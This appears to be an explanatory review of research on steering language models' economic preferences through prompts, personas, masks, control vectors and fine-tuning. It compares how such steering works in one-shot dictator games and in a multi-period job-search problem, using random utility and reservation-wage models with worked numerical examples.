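# How well steered preferences in language models carry over from one-shot choices to multi-step decisions

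## What it means to steer and measure a language model's preferences

Researchers can steer a large language model towards fairer, more selfish, more patient or more cautious choices by rewording its instructions or by altering its internal computations while it runs. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that this steering works better when a model makes a single decision about dividing money than when it has to weigh a job offer today against better offers that may come later. The models' choices also looked less stable and more random in the job-search problem. An earlier version of the paper (Cook, 2025) reported the same contrast and linked it to the complexity of the task, though there are other possible explanations.

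A preference here is a pattern in a model's choices that an observer can describe as weighing some outcomes above others. The word implies no feeling or desire (see Cook and colleagues). Steering is any deliberate change to a model's prompt (the text it receives) or activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) meant to shift its choices in a chosen direction. When steering works poorly, the model's weighing of outcomes may not have changed, or it may have changed while the choices became so erratic that the change is hard to see. Telling these cases apart requires tools from economics.

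### Inferring preferences from choices

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that we can infer what people value from their choices, without asking them. If someone chooses an apple over a pear and a pear over a plum, we can infer that they rank the apple first, the pear second and the plum third. This works only if their choices are consistent. If they also choose the plum over the apple, no ranking fits, and a trader could in principle keep offering them the fruit they prefer to the one they have, charging a small fee for each swap, forever.

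Revealed preference suits language models well because an experimenter can give a model thousands of choices without having to trust what it writes about itself. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the consistency of twelve models by having them choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a measure of risk. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve favoured it. Circular rankings were rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku produced them in about one in seven testable cases. The models were much worse at ignoring things that should not matter. Many strongly favoured one label when both labels described the same portfolio, and adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two changed how strongly a model favoured one of those two over the other. So a model can rank options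 sensibly even though the strength of its preference depends on how the options are labelled and what else is offered.

### Preference and noise

Language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Economists met this problem with human subjects long ago, and their standard tool for it is the random utility model. It gives each option a value

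u = v + λε

where v is the fixed part, ε is a fresh random draw for each option on each occasion, and λ (lambda) sets how much the random part counts. The chooser takes whichever option has the highest u. The fixed part is the preference; the random part is choice noise.

Suppose there are two options, A and B. A wins whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than (v(A) − v(B))/λ. The usual assumption is that the random draws follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use for things like the highest flood in a year. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a known and simple distribution, the logistic, and the chance of choosing A comes out as

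P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(A) − v(B))/λ))

With more than two options, the probability of choosing an option with value v is proportional to e^(v/λ), which is called the softmax rule. The best option is chosen nearly every time when λ is close to zero, and all options become about equally likely when λ is very large.

A small example shows why the distinction matters for steering. A model has $10 and can either keep it all or split it evenly with a stranger. Let v be the model's own dollars minus 0.7 times the gap in dollars between the two parties. The even split is then worth 5, and keeping everything is worth 10 − 7 = 3. With λ = 1, the model splits evenly 88% of the time. An experimenter then steers the model towards selfishness, and the figure drops to 62%. The weight on inequality could have fallen from 0.7 to 0.55, or it could have stayed at 0.7 while λ rose from 1 to 4. In the second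 case, the model's choices are more erratic but the model is no more selfish than before. A choice between $5 for each party and $4 for each can distinguish the two explanations. Neither option involves inequality, so only the change in λ would affect how often the model picks each one.

| | Chooses an even split over keeping all $10 | Chooses $5 each over $4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering (weight 0.7, λ = 1) | 88% | 73% |
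| Preference changed (weight 0.55, λ = 1) | 62% | 73% |
| Noise increased (weight 0.7, λ = 4) | 62% | 56% |

If the weight falls to 0.3, the model splits evenly only 12% of the time. Noise alone could not cause this reversal, because it can only move choices towards 50%.

Doubling both λ and every v leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a chooser who cares twice as much about everything is indistinguishable from one with half the noise. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention. Cook and colleagues give the language model's own money a weight of exactly one, as in the example above, and estimate everything else relative to it.

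A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, divides the scores by a setting called temperature, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule. Buchanan and Foster prove that when a model answers with a single token, this procedure is exactly a random utility model in which the logits are the fixed part and the temperature is λ. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can read the logits directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

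Their estimates show that two models can have similar preferences but very different noise. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, small models from Meta and Google, trade off risk against return at nearly the same rate, but the same difference in value moves Gemma's logits about six times as far. Leaving aside the effect of listing order, if one portfolio were better by ten percentage points of return after subtracting the penalty for risk, Llama would choose it about 60% of the time and Gemma about 92%. Someone who looked only at how often each model chose the better portfolio might conclude that the two models valued different things.

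The exact result holds only for a single token. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, every random draw along the way can affect the outcome, and λ summarizes all of that randomness. It also absorbs mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that their own noise parameter cannot distinguish a model that misjudges the options from one that judges them well but picks carelessly. They therefore add other ways for a choice to go wrong: giving later rounds less weight, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous action out of habit, and occasionally choosing without regard to value. A player who puts little into a common fund may care little about the other player, or may not be looking past the current round. Including these mechanisms improved predictions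 of choices that the researchers had held out of the fitting, so they seem to capture something real, although Abels and colleagues do not claim that the fit uniquely separates preferences from decision errors.

### How researchers steer a model

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of adapting a trained model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers learned in training), and activation steering changes the intermediate results while the model runs. The paper uses "steering" only for the last of these, but economists, including Cook and colleagues, also use it for prompting.

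**Persona prompts** change only the model's input, instructing it to answer as a described person. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional people from a synthetic dataset that mirrors the US population. One is a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas with a high-school education and "Southern charm". Her description doesn't mention how much she would give a stranger, so the model has to infer that preference from her biography. Abels and colleagues wrote more direct personas, which state what the agent should care about, such as its own earnings, the other player's earnings, equality or the environment, and leave the model to work out how to act on it. If a biographical persona fails to produce a preference, that is weak evidence that the preference resists steering, because the prompt may never have specified one.

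**Prompt masking** keeps the model's role but rewrites the problem as a different story with the same payoffs. The best-known case in Cook and colleagues starts from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a pot to offer another, who cannot punish a low offer. In the masked version, a currency trader with a $100,000 position may offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. In both versions, an offer of zero earns the most money. Masking is useful because models are trained on the economics literature, so they often recognise a textbook game and may repeat what the textbook says people do. But the trading story also replaces a friendly stranger with a buyer in a market. If a model becomes more selfish under the mask, it may have stopped repeating the literature, or it may be following the different social norms associated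 with currency markets in its training text.

**Control vectors**, also called steering vectors, leave the wording alone and work inside the model. Cook and colleagues build one as follows.

1. They write two prompts that differ in a few words. One begins "You are a rationally optimizing agent", the other "You are a fair and equitable agent", and both continue with the same currency-trading story.
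2. They run the model on each prompt and record its activations at each layer, the successive stages through which it processes text.
3. They subtract one set of activations from the other. Since the prompts share everything except the contrast between self-interest and fairness, the difference should point along that contrast.
4. They repeat this with many pairs that use different synonyms and put the key phrase in different places, so that the result does not hang on one choice of words.
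5. While the model answers a new question, they multiply the resulting vector by a number, the steering strength, and add it to the activations.

Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three. Suppose a layer produces (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the self-interested prompt and (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) for the fair one. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.6, 0, −0.2). At a strength of 0.5, the researcher adds (0.3, 0, −0.1) to whatever that layer computes for the new question, and the later layers work from the sum. A negative strength pushes the model towards fairness instead.

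Steering is attractive because the experimenter can strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off without retraining the model. The method does assume that a concept such as fairness corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues think this holds widely enough to be useful, but they warn that models store many concepts in overlapping form, so a push along one direction can disturb others. The method doesn't guarantee that a push will change v and leave λ unchanged.

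**Fine-tuning** changes a model's weights, so its effects persist from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster used it to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen risk attitude. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference between the two logits that the target preference implied, then trained the model to match it. With targets of 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and 0.0045 on their risk-aversion scale, the tuned models measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios they had not seen in training. This is precise control, and good evidence that a model can hold a specified preference in a narrow domain. But the test questions were one-token choices between portfolios, so the experiment doesn't show whether the preference would hold over a longer horizon.

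### One decision, many periods, many turns

The term "multi-step decision" covers situations that place quite different demands on a model. In a one-shot choice, such as the dictator game, the model reads the offer and names a number, and nothing it decides later affects the payoff.

The job-search problem is a multi-period problem, in which the best answer depends on the future. Cook and colleagues tell the model how much unemployment benefit it receives each day, what wages employers typically offer, how much those offers vary and how likely it is to die in any given period. Then they state today's offer and ask for a yes or a no. To answer well, the model has to compare a permanent wage with the value of continuing to wait. That value depends on its discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. But the later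 periods exist only in the description, and the model answers one question about one offer without facing the consequences of turning it down. The Federal Reserve result therefore concerns steering in a problem about time, and Cook and colleagues did not test whether steering lasts through a long interaction.

That would take a multi-turn run, in which the model answers or acts repeatedly and sees its own earlier outputs. Abels and colleagues ran games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner. In each round, both players received ten tokens of game money and decided how much to put into a common fund or how much to take from a shared resource. The history of play stayed in the prompt, so the model would see a stray choice from round one when choosing in round two, and might then make similar choices or correct for it. Control vectors add a further complication, because activations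 stored from earlier turns can still carry their effect.

A decision task can cover many time periods without taking many conversational turns, and vice versa. An experimenter could have a model play the dictator game ten times in one conversation, which requires no planning, or pose a thirty-year savings decision as a single question. If steering fails on the savings question, the difficulty of the calculation may be the cause, but it is unlikely to explain why steering fades over ten rounds of a simple game.

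### What "carrying over" could mean

Steering carries over in the weakest sense if its effect keeps the same direction, so that a persona that makes a model more generous in one setting also makes it more generous in another, by any amount. It carries over in a stronger sense if the effect also keeps its size. Spread can carry over too, if the steered choices are as tightly bunched in the new setting as in the old. In the random utility model, direction and size concern v, and spread depends largely on λ. A user who gives a model a thousand small decisions may care mainly about the average choice, while someone who relies on it for one large decision has more reason to worry about the spread.

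Abels and colleagues give the clearest example of steering whose direction carries over better than its size. They gave three open models 23 personas with known target weights, then estimated the weights implied by each model's choices in a battery of one-shot questions and in three multi-round games. Targets and estimates correlated at 0.83 in the one-shot battery and at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games, so the instructions broadly worked in both settings. But some estimated weights were far from their targets. A persona told to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.95 in the one-shot questions and 0.99 in a game about averting a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about drawing on a common stock that can collapse. The games also showed little difference between personas meant to give material payoffs a weight of one third and those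 meant to give them a weight of one half, with average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Abels and colleagues used a single wording for each persona and told the models in advance how their partners would play, so these figures may not hold with other wordings or less predictable partners.

A model's preferences before steering can also differ between one-shot questions and games. With no persona, the same three models weighted their partner's payoff about as heavily as their own in the one-shot questions but gave it almost no weight in the games. A steered model that looks selfish in a game may therefore have become much more generous or not changed at all, and only a comparison with the unsteered model in the same game can show which.

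Effect sizes are even harder to compare in the Federal Reserve study. Its control vector for the dictator game targeted fairness, while those for job search targeted patience and risk tolerance, and a share of a pot and a discount factor have no common unit. Cook and colleagues can report how reliably each vector moved choices in the intended direction. But they did not test the same steered preference in both a one-shot and a multi-period choice, so the gap between their two results could come from the change of task, the change of preference, or both.

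## Steering in one-shot allocation games

In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, a model offers the other player a proportion p of a pot of money. The model keeps the rest if the other player accepts and the whole pot if the other player refuses, so offering nothing earns it the most. In the better-known ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so a low offer is risky.

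### Offers before any steering

Cook and colleagues ran the game on ten open-weight models: three from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They collected 120 answers from each model, varying the size of the pot, whether the model had to explain its answer, and the wording. In the first-person wording, the user is the other player and the pot "must be divided between us". In the third-person wording, the model plays as Player A against Player B. In the adviser wording, the model helps Player A decide and is reminded that Player A wants as many points as possible.

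The table shows the average offer under each wording, calculated from the published regression coefficients for answers without an explanation. It leaves out pot size, which made no meaningful difference.

| Model | Adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
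| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Eight of the ten models offer close to half when playing as Player A. Gemma 3 offers nothing under any wording, and Maverick offers almost nothing except when the user is the recipient.

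To check that the models could handle a problem of this kind, Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the model divides the pot and the other player picks which part to take. An even split is the sensible answer because the other player will take the larger part. The eight models tested did well. Six averaged within three percentage points of half in the adviser wording, and the highest average was about 60%. But an even split is both the fair and the self-interested choice here, so a model that says "half" whenever someone asks it to divide money would also pass.

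The adviser column suggests that some models may be doing something like this. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommend giving away about half even when Player A only wants points, which is bad advice. The models' explanations point to another kind of confusion. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by saying that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, but in the dictator game acceptance costs the model money. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from wrongly treating refusal as a risk, a habit learned from the large literature on the ultimatum game.

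Still, the tendency towards half extends beyond these ten models and these prompts. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight others, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten neutral phrasings of the game and ten repetitions of each. Most centred on an even split. When they departed from it, they usually gave away more, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to keep the money. Human dictators give away about 28% on average, according to the meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues use as their benchmark.

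### Estimating the aversion to inequality

To get from offers to a preference, Cook and colleagues borrowed a theory of human fairness. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but often hold back when they bargain one to one. In 1999, the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that both habits make sense if some people dislike unequal outcomes. For the dictator game, with the pot counted as 1, the value of an offer p is

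v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the model keeps. The second applies when the model ends up ahead, and α is the weight it puts on its lead. The third applies when it ends up behind, with weight β.

If a model offering less than half raises its offer by a tenth of the pot, it loses 0.1 of the pot but its lead shrinks by 0.2, so the raise is worthwhile if α is above 0.5. Beyond half, every increase costs money and puts the model further behind. The best offer is nothing if α is below 0.5 and exactly half if α is above it. An offer of 40% is never best, so under this theory it can only be noise.

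Cook and colleagues add that noise with the random utility model and let the offer vary in steps of a tenth. They report their estimates as logarithms. Phi 4 has ln α = 0.394, ln β = 0.597 and ln λ = −1.163, which gives α ≈ 1.48, β ≈ 1.82 and λ ≈ 0.31. The values of three possible offers are then

- nothing: 1 − 1.48 = −0.48
- 40%: 0.6 − 1.48 × 0.2 = 0.30
- half: 0.5

The softmax rule turns these into relative probabilities. For Phi 4, an even split scores 0.98 higher than offering nothing, and e^(0.98/0.31) is about 23, so the model is about 23 times as likely to split evenly as to offer nothing. An even split scores only 0.197 higher than an offer of 40%, so it is about 1.9 times as likely. If the menu runs from 0 to 100%, Phi 4 should pick exactly half about 42% of the time. OLMo 2's estimates imply a stronger preference, with an even split about 5.5 times as likely as an offer of 40%.

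Cook and colleagues conclude that the preferences are consistent, because they don't depend on the size of the pot, and that the theory explains them well, because λ is small. The first conclusion is persuasive for these models but doesn't hold for all models, since Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away a larger share of larger sums. The second is weaker because, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, the theory is flexible enough to rationalise almost any pattern of offers. It also misdescribes some offers. Phi 4 explained its 40% offer as a balance between fairness and self-interest, but the equation has no term for a deliberate compromise, so the compromise is counted as part of λ.

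A more basic problem is that the offers cannot identify λ separately from α and β. The value of an offer rises with slope 2α − 1 below half and falls with slope 1 + 2β above half. The softmax rule divides both slopes by λ, so the offers determine only two numbers, (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, for three unknowns. For Phi 4, α = 0.81, β = 0.24 and λ = 0.10 produce almost exactly the same probabilities as the published estimates. The earlier example's choice between $5 each and $4 each would identify λ, but the dictator game includes no such choice, because any extra dollar the model keeps also widens its lead or narrows its deficit.

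This affects the claim that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. The claim also depends on matching the right coefficients, which the papers label differently. In the original theory, α is the weight on being behind, which economists often call envy, and β is the weight on being ahead, or guilt. Cook and colleagues swap the two letters. Their human benchmark comes from Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, which keeps the original letters and reports averages of 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt. A revised version, also from 2022, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, reports 0.467 and 0.331.

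Cook and colleagues quote human values equivalent to α = 0.42 and β = 0.49. The 0.42 is close to the human figure for envy, but they compare it with the models' guilt coefficient. The 0.49 matches neither average in the first version. Phi 4's guilt coefficient of 1.48 is between four and five times the human average for guilt, while the published comparison implies about three and a half times.

However, the size of that gap is unreliable. A guilt coefficient above 1 means that a player would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values as implausible, and none of the human estimates in the first meta-analysis exceeds 1. The published estimates put every fitted language model except Maverick above 1. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. The alternative fit for Phi 4 puts guilt at a more ordinary 0.81 and envy at 0.24, which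 is below the human average. An even split is the best offer only if guilt is above 0.5, and the human average is about 0.3. So Phi 4 acts as if it dislikes being ahead more than the average person does, but these offers can't show by how much, or whether it is more envious.

The steering results don't depend on any of this, since they concern how the offers themselves move.

### Steering through the prompt

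Even in the table of unsteered offers, the prompt's wording steers the models. Llama 4 Scout offers 1% when advising Player A and about 45% when it is a player, while Mistral Small 3.1 goes from 1% as an adviser to 44% in the third-person wording. Cook and colleagues attribute these shifts to the model's role. But only the adviser wording states Player A's objective, so the models may simply be doing what the prompt asks. Testing an adviser prompt without the objective, or a player prompt with it, would separate the two explanations.

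The first-person and third-person wordings are a cleaner comparison, because both make the model a player and neither states a goal. The two Mistral Small models offer less to the user than to an anonymous Player B: 16% versus 44% for one, and 29% versus 51% for the other. Maverick offers the user more, and several models' offers hardly change.

Incidental changes to a prompt can affect allocations as much as deliberate steering. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, markedly more generous. Gemini was also far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". DeepSeek and Claude barely departed from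 an even split when the amount, unit or phrasing changed. An experimenter who wants to show that a prompt has steered a model like Gemini therefore needs to show a larger effect than incidental wording produces.

**Biographical personas** had little effect on offers in most models. Cook and colleagues collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models playing as their 60 fictional Americans. Which person the model was playing explained about 65% of the variation in offers for Gemma 3, but only 1% to 6% for each of the others. Moving the same description between the system prompt and the user's message also changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points.

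This statistic measures differences between personas, so it would miss a shift common to all of them. Such a shift occurs in Gemma 3, which offers nothing in the first-person game without a persona and a positive amount with one. For most models, though, the persona seems to have changed the explanation more than the choice. Playing an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and defended it as a practical approach in line with its professional values.

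Instructions that name the preference work better, and a single adjective can steer a model when a whole biography usually can't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, added one adjective to the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away an average of 46.4% of $100 as "a decision maker", 49.1% as "a generous decision maker", and still 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". Similar pairs of prompts with other sums and synonyms produced the same pattern.

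**Masks** can produce much larger changes. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 both offer around half in the plain game, but in two stories about a landlord and a rent discount, Phi 4 offered about 16% and 6%, and OLMo 2 about 22% and 6%. The models' written reasoning suggests that masks work partly by keeping the models from drawing on the academic literature.

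The masks don't work uniformly. Phi 4 still gave about 53% in a story about selling leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance, and Gemma 3, which offers nothing in the plain game, rose to about 13% in the landlord stories. The trading story also changes the task as well as the setting. The model has to say what a trader should choose, so it is again giving advice, and both Llama 4 models were already close to zero as advisers. The drops in Phi 4 and OLMo 2 are more convincing evidence that the masks work, because those two models recommended about half even as advisers.

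Cook and colleagues chose stories with increasing social distance, since people give less to strangers. The yen story tests that idea directly, because the buyer is a best friend in one version and an acquaintance in the other. Changing the buyer moved average offers by at most about two percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the five models. Social distance may matter when the contrast is larger, but something else about the market stories probably explains most of their effect. Cook and colleagues also report finding their masks through substantial trial and error, so a mask that works on one model is poor evidence that a newly written one will work on another.

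### Steering through the activations

Cook and colleagues built their fairness control vector only from prompts that used the currency-trading story. They then added the vector while Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 played, and sampled about 100 answers at each steering strength.

The vector made little difference in the trading story itself, because the models' offers were mostly close to zero already, which left little room for more selfishness. In the plain dictator game, it shifted offers considerably, towards nothing at positive strengths and towards half at negative strengths. This is the study's best evidence that steering changes something more general than the response to one prompt, because the vector came from a story about traders and still worked in a game without them.

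The shifts towards selfishness must reflect a change in how the models value the offers, at least in the terms of the random utility model. If the vector had only made the models more erratic, the extra noise would have pulled the average offer towards 50%, so it couldn't have turned a model that usually splits evenly into one that usually gives nothing. Shifts towards fairness are more ambiguous. Gemma 3 moved towards an even split only at extreme strengths, where an average near half could mean either that it had become fair or that its answers had become scattered. Distinguishing between the two requires looking at the shape of the distribution.

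The strength setting also gives only coarse control over offers. With random sampling switched off, offers tended to drop sharply around a strength of zero, where the vector changes direction, and the curves were so jagged that Cook and colleagues smoothed them for publication.

Zhang and colleagues examined what such a vector contains using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts and searched for the features that accounted for the difference. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they repeated the comparison with eight variations and kept only features that differed in the same direction every time. They then took the 2,048 strongest, or 0.024% of the total.

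They then swapped activations between the two conditions. For instance, the model read the generous prompt while some of its features were set to their values under the selfish prompt. Swapping a group of features that are relatively more active in multi-step reasoning problems had the largest effect, cutting average giving by 10.3 percentage points, a little over a third of the gap between the two prompts. Swapping features more typical of quick judgements about sentiment or stereotypes cut it by 1.0 point, and swapping a random selection of the remaining features cut it by 0.6.

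Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from both groups of features and applied it, unchanged, to other games. In the trust game, an investor sends some of $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return part of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with the vector, and 2.8% with the vector reversed. Noise is unlikely to explain these results, since the same vector moved the choice substantially in both directions. The vector also raised contributions to a fund shared by four players and offers in the ultimatum game, and reversing it lowered both.

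The "altruism" vector may encode fairness rather than kindness. It raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game, whereas an altruistic responder would accept less than one who insists on equal shares. The vector might also just push answers towards larger numbers, because a higher number counted as more prosocial in all of these games. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran placebo tests on three short arithmetic puzzles, including the one about the price of a bat and a ball, and found that steering barely changed the answers.

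The arithmetic result rules out a crude numerical shift. It is weaker evidence against a subtle one, because an arithmetic puzzle has a right answer, while a division of money leaves the model free to choose among many amounts. The reversed vector did not produce larger numbers, but this doesn't rule out a subtle shift either, because reversing a vector that raises numbers would lower them. A better placebo would be a game in which the generous choice is the smaller number, such as deciding how much to take from another player.

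Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, come close to running such a test. They derived an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5 7B from everyday dilemmas, such as ones about charity and helping colleagues, without using any economic games. They then tested it on six games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the model chooses a word rather than a number, the steered model cooperated more often. The model and vector are different here, but the result makes it more plausible that such vectors can shift social behaviour as well as numbers. In the dictator game, average giving rose from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55, and noise alone could not have raised it above $50.

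Steering the same model towards selfishness was much less successful. Mildly negative strengths made it slightly more selfish, but beyond −2 its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single direction in the model's activations. The starting point also matters, because a model that gives only $15 can't become much more selfish, but this wouldn't explain why its offers rose. Extra noise might explain the rise, since it pulls a low average towards $50, and the answers did become less coherent as steering grew stronger. At extreme strengths the model sometimes gave reasons that didn't match its choice, or drifted between English and Chinese. But Sun and Zhang also found that repeated answers varied less at those strengths, which one wouldn't expect from noise.

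Their results also show why it is risky to judge steering by what a model writes. In a game where the model decides how much to compensate someone for a past loss, a second language model rated its answers for altruism. The ratings tripled between no steering and maximum strength, but the compensation rose by only half. In trust games with a partner who had previously kept everything, steering with a separate forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving but send less money. It sent around $30 after writing about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps.

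### How reliable one-shot steering is

Steering a model towards a chosen side usually works when the intervention specifies the preference directly and the model's baseline allocation leaves room to move that way. A control vector or a plain adjective specifies the preference directly, but a biography usually doesn't. Differences in baseline explain much of the apparent disagreement between the studies. Llama 3.1 8B starts near an even split, so "generous" adds less than three percentage points and "selfish" removes 24. Qwen starts at $15, so it can rise much further than it can fall. Gemma 3 is an exception because it starts at zero but still needs extreme steering to move up.

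The size of the shift is much harder to predict. None of these studies offers a rule for choosing the steering strength that would make a new model give away, say, 30%, so an experimenter would have to find it by testing. High strengths can also damage the answers. The evidence for control vectors comes from six models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and larger models could respond differently. The experiments mostly report how offers shift, without separating changes in preference from changes in noise at each strength.

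In the one-shot games that Cook and colleagues compared with job search, they could usually choose which way steering shifted the model's choices, but the steering was not precise. The trust and public-goods results show that this kind of control can carry over to a new game with different payoffs. If it weakens in a multi-period problem, the change of task alone is not enough to explain why.

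## Steering in a job-search problem with many periods

An unemployed worker who receives a job offer can take it or wait for a better one. Waiting costs money now but may bring in more later, so the choice depends partly on patience. Cook and colleagues used this problem to measure patience in language models and then to steer it. They tested eight of the ten models from the dictator game, leaving out the two Llama 4 models because of their size and complexity.

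### Why a job seeker should have a reservation wage

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, described a worker who receives one offer at a time, knows how wages vary for people with similar skills, and pays a cost for every period of searching. The worker's best policy is to set a single critical wage, refuse offers below it and accept any offer above it. The simplest version ignored time preference, and a more general one added a discount factor.

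A worker who lives for only two periods, the starting point in the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), makes the trade-off easy to see. Suppose unemployment pays $80 and employers offer either $100 or $200, with equal probability. Today's offer is $100. A worker who accepts gets $100 today and $100 tomorrow. One who refuses gets $80 today and, on average, $150 tomorrow. If β is the discount factor, accepting is worth 100 + 100β and refusing is worth 80 + 150β, so refusing is better when β is above 0.4. A single answer therefore reveals something about the worker's patience. (This β has nothing to do with the inequality weight that had the same letter in the dictator game.)

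The version in Cook and colleagues has no fixed last period. It has four ingredients:

- a benefit b, which the worker receives every day while unemployed
- a new wage offer each day, which varies at random around a known average
- a job that pays the accepted wage every day from then on
- a probability p_e that the worker dies on any given day, which ends all payments

The risk of death makes a worker value future money less, just as impatience does. Suppose a worker would give tomorrow's money a weight of 0.99 if survival were certain, but has a 10% chance of dying first. Tomorrow's money is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 as much as today's. In general, the worker behaves as if the discount factor were multiplied by the chance of survival, a result that Border (2000) leaves as an exercise in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*. From here on, β includes the chance of survival.

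Accepting a wage w is worth w + βw + β²w + …, which adds up to w/(1 − β). Refusing is worth b today plus β times the average value of facing tomorrow's offer. The value of accepting rises with w, while the value of refusing doesn't depend on w because the worker loses today's offer and tomorrow's is an independent draw. The two values are equal at exactly one wage, the reservation wage w̄, which is the lowest offer the worker should accept.

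We can find it in a few steps.

1. At w̄ the worker is indifferent, so refusing must be worth the same as accepting w̄, which is w̄/(1 − β).
2. Tomorrow the worker will either accept the new offer w or refuse it, whichever is better. That choice is worth max(w, w̄)/(1 − β).
3. Refusing today is therefore worth b + β·E[max(w, w̄)]/(1 − β), where E means the average over all possible offers.
4. Setting this equal to w̄/(1 − β) and multiplying by 1 − β gives w̄ = (1 − β)b + β·E[max(w, w̄)].
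5. Subtracting (1 − β)b and βw̄ from both sides gives the reservation-wage condition:

(1 − β)(w̄ − b) = β·E[max(w − w̄, 0)]

The term w̄ − b is what the worker gives up today by refusing an offer of w̄. The average on the right is the expected improvement from tomorrow's offer, counting offers below w̄ as no improvement. A more patient worker gives more weight to this improvement, which would last for the rest of the job, and so holds out for a higher wage.

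The condition also works in reverse. If we know the reservation wage, we can solve for the discount factor:

β = (w̄ − b) / (w̄ − b + E[max(w − w̄, 0)])

The table applies this formula to a worker who receives $150 a day in benefits and whose offers follow a normal distribution with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50.

| Lowest wage accepted | Given up today by refusing it | Expected improvement tomorrow | Implied β |
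|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $0 | $54.2 | 0 |
| $175 | $25 | $34.9 | 0.42 |
| $200 | $50 | $19.9 | 0.71 |
| $225 | $75 | $9.9 | 0.88 |
| $250 | $100 | $4.2 | 0.96 |

No discount factor between 0 and 1 can explain a worker accepting $140, since even someone who cared only about today would prefer the benefit.

### Many periods, but one question at a time

The baseline prompt describes the job search in plain words and instructs the model to maximise its lifetime income. It ends with one wage offer, which the model accepts or refuses without having to explain why.

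In early tests, many models immediately recognised this as McCall's problem, so Cook and colleagues wrote two masked versions with the same mathematical structure. In the "market game", the model is a seller with one good and a reserve price of b. In the "asset game", it owns a financial instrument that pays a dividend of b each period, and other traders offer to buy it for a stream of payments. The chance of death becomes a chance that the game ends or the market collapses.

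None of the three prompts includes earlier offers or the model's earlier answers. The market game prompt gives the average and spread of prices in previous rounds, but it too includes only one actual offer.

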